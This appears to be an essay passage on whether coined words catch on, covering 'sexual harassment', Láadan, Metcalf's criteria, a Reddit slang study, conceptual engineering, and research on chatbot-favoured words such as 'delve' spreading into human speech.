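The phrase spread quickly. The *New York Times* used it in a headline in August 1975. In 1980 the American agency that enforces employment law issued guidelines defining sexual harassment, and in 1986 the Supreme Court agreed that it could be illegal discrimination. After that, a woman who used the phrase could get a result that Wood could not. It is hard to say how much the name achieved by itself, because it spread together with a political movement, a legal theory and penalties for employers.

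### Words you have always needed

Most words that people invent to fill gaps have no such support. In 1914 the American humorist Gelett Burgess published a dictionary of about a hundred words that he claimed everyone had always needed. "Blurb", which he had coined some years earlier, is the only one still commonly used with his meaning. Douglas Adams and John Lloyd's *The Meaning of Liff* (1983) gives British place names to familiar experiences that have no name. Readers recognise the experiences at once and enjoy the joke, but hardly anyone uses the words.

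Suzette Haden Elgin, an American linguist and novelist, tried to supply missing words in the early 1980s by constructing Láadan, a language meant to express women's perceptions better than existing languages did. Her word *radíidin* means a holiday that is really a burden because of the cooking and guests. She gave women ten years to adopt the language or replace it with a better one. They did neither, and she concluded that the experiment had failed in that respect.

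*Radíidin* names something that many people recognise but have no single word for, as "sexual harassment" did in 1975. So a real gap and a good definition are not enough to make a new word catch on. Someone tired of a family holiday can complain in a sentence, and it matters little how the listener classifies the complaint, whereas Wood's benefit depended on how hers was classified.

### Which new words survive?

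Allan Metcalf, a longtime officer of the American Dialect Society, tried to say in advance which words would last. In *Predicting New Words* he gave each word up to two points on each of five criteria:

- how frequently people use it;
- how unobtrusive it is, meaning that it doesn't sound like an invention;
- how diverse its users and the situations they use it in are;
- whether it generates other forms and meanings, as "blog" led to "blogger";
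- how long the thing it names will endure.

New words catch on more easily when they are unobtrusive, which helps explain why the humorists' coinages rarely last. A clever word draws attention to itself, so people repeat it as a joke and then go back to talking normally. "Sexual harassment" combines two familiar words, so someone could hear it for the first time without noticing that it was new. By this standard, super_chess_37, the name Kim and colleagues gave their imaginary chess concept, is unlikely to catch on outside their paper.

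Metcalf's criteria are sensible, but some measure success that a word has already had. A frequent word with many users and several derived forms has already caught on, so predicting its success adds little. A proper test has to use early data to predict whether a word will succeed later.

Stewart and Eisenstein (2017), in *Making "fetch" happen*, ran such a test on 1.6 billion comments from the discussion site Reddit, written between 2013 and 2016. They compared 1,120 slang words that were growing, such as "lmao", with 530 that grew and then declined, such as "wot" for "what". They measured how many users, discussions and sections of the site each word had reached, and also the variety of wording around it. For this they counted the different three-word sequences that contained the word. Common words naturally occur in more sequences, so they subtracted the number expected for a word that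 common:

D = log(sequences found) − log(sequences expected).

For example, if words of a certain frequency typically occur in 1,000 different sequences and a new word occurs in 1,500, then D = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A word that people use only in one catchphrase has a low D.

The variety of wording around a word was a better guide to whether the word was growing or declining than any measure of how widely it had spread among people. In samples with equal numbers of growing and declining words, a word in the tenth with the least varied wording for their frequency had less than a 40% chance of being a growing word, after adjustment for the other measures. A word in the tenth with the most varied wording had nearly a 70% chance. "Kinda" appeared in more varied wording for its frequency than "sorta", and did better.

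That difference is useful for comparing groups of words, but it poorly predicts how any one word will do. Among growing words, D explained only 0.6% of the variation in how much their frequency changed over a year, and 1.3% over two years. Every word in the study had also ranked among the 100,000 most common on Reddit. Most coined words never get that far, and the study can't show what stops them.

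If people met "~short" only in the one sentence used in basic neologism learning, it would resemble the catchphrases that disappear. The varied sentences that helped the model may also help people, but for a different reason. People have more occasions to use a word that fits many sentences.

### Can anyone control what a word means?

Even a word that survives may not keep the meaning its inventor gave it. Some philosophers want to improve the concepts people use by changing what words mean, which they call conceptual engineering. Herman Cappelen argues in *Fixing Language* (2018) that nobody controls this process. He builds on Kripke and Putnam's account, in which a word's meaning depends partly on past use, on experts and on the world itself, and he argues that these factors are too numerous and obscure for anyone to steer. He still thinks people should try to improve meanings, much as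 they try to improve society without being able to control it.

"Madagascar" is a standard example in this debate. According to the philosopher Gareth Evans, the name originally referred to part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood it and applied it to the island. He meant to use the name as everyone else did, yet it acquired a new meaning that nobody had chosen.

Steffen Koch replied in 2021 that Cappelen sets too high a standard for control. No individual can change a word's meaning at will, but a group may be able to do so over a long time by changing how people use the word. Mark Pinder pointed out in the same year that speakers do control what they themselves mean on a given occasion, and if enough of them mean the same new thing, the word's public meaning may follow. Max Deutsch had already objected that speakers achieve little by deciding what they themselves mean,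 and that nobody knows how to make the more useful change to what a word means in the language.

The disagreement is partly about how much influence counts as control, and past deliberate changes support a middle position. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union redefined "planet" to exclude Pluto, and textbooks followed. Astronomers have a recognised authority, and most other people have little reason to resist it. The women at Cornell had no such authority over the phrase "sexual harassment". It kept its core meaning, but courts and agencies decided its limits, and in 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that the law also covers harassment between people of the same sex. The women strongly influenced the phrase but could not have kept its meaning fixed.

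Cappelen's doubts apply less when someone first coins a word, since there is no earlier use to overcome, but they apply fully once other people pick it up. A word trained into a language model would add an unusual complication, because its embedding stays the same until somebody retrains it, while the people who use the word would gradually change what they mean by it. The word could end up standing for one concept in the model and a different one among people, without their noticing when this happened.

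### What "delve" shows about chatbots and speech

Language models already affect the words people use. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, used words such as "delve", "showcase" and "meticulous" unusually often, and these soon became more common in scientific writing. That increase alone is weak evidence of a change in people's own vocabulary, because many authors had ChatGPT edit their text, so unscripted speech is better evidence.

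In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) examined 824,634 podcast episodes screened for spontaneous conversation. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they estimated how its use would have changed without ChatGPT, using a combination of other words whose use had followed the same course before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release. In a general sample, it was only 9% above. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, use of 28 rose in the science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly.

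Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024. In the latest version of the study, with data up to April 2026, its use in science and technology podcasts is 15% below the estimate. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed up. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid "delve" once it became notorious as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models also use it less.

Written English shows the same pattern. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) puts "delve" first among the words that rose and then dropped in scientific papers. *How Did Writing Change At CHI* (2026) follows 17 such words in papers from a large conference on human–computer interaction. Eleven had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, and seven of those had fallen below their original level by 2026. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that words typical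 of AI became more common in news writing in 26 languages and less common in eight.

A smaller study of speech gives weaker support. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) compared 22 million words from 17 podcasts before and after 2022. Twenty words associated with AI rose by about 23% on average, while their synonyms hardly changed. But one podcast, Lex Fridman's, supplied about 21% of the words in the earlier period and 31% in the later one, so some of the rise could reflect how he and his guests talk.

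Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment, which avoids such problems. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

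Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, found that ChatGPT users adapt their style to it about as much as they would to another person. But a popular chatbot talks to millions of people at once and tends to use the same words with all of them. It could expose people to a coined word often and in many settings, which Elgin could not do for *radíidin*.

But everyone in these studies already knew what the words meant. A person who starts saying "delve" instead of "explore", or "mug" instead of "cup", has changed a habit without learning a concept, and exposure alone is enough for that. "Prompt" also became more common in the same podcasts after 2022. Yakura and colleagues attribute this to people needing to talk about a new activity, giving instructions to language models. That is closer to supplying a missing word, though people learned what prompting was by doing it.

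Counting how often people say a new word therefore could not show whether they had learned a machine's concept. People may also avoid the new word. The use of "delve" has declined, and if people avoid an ordinary English word because it sounds like a machine, they may be even less willing to use one coined for a machine's concept.
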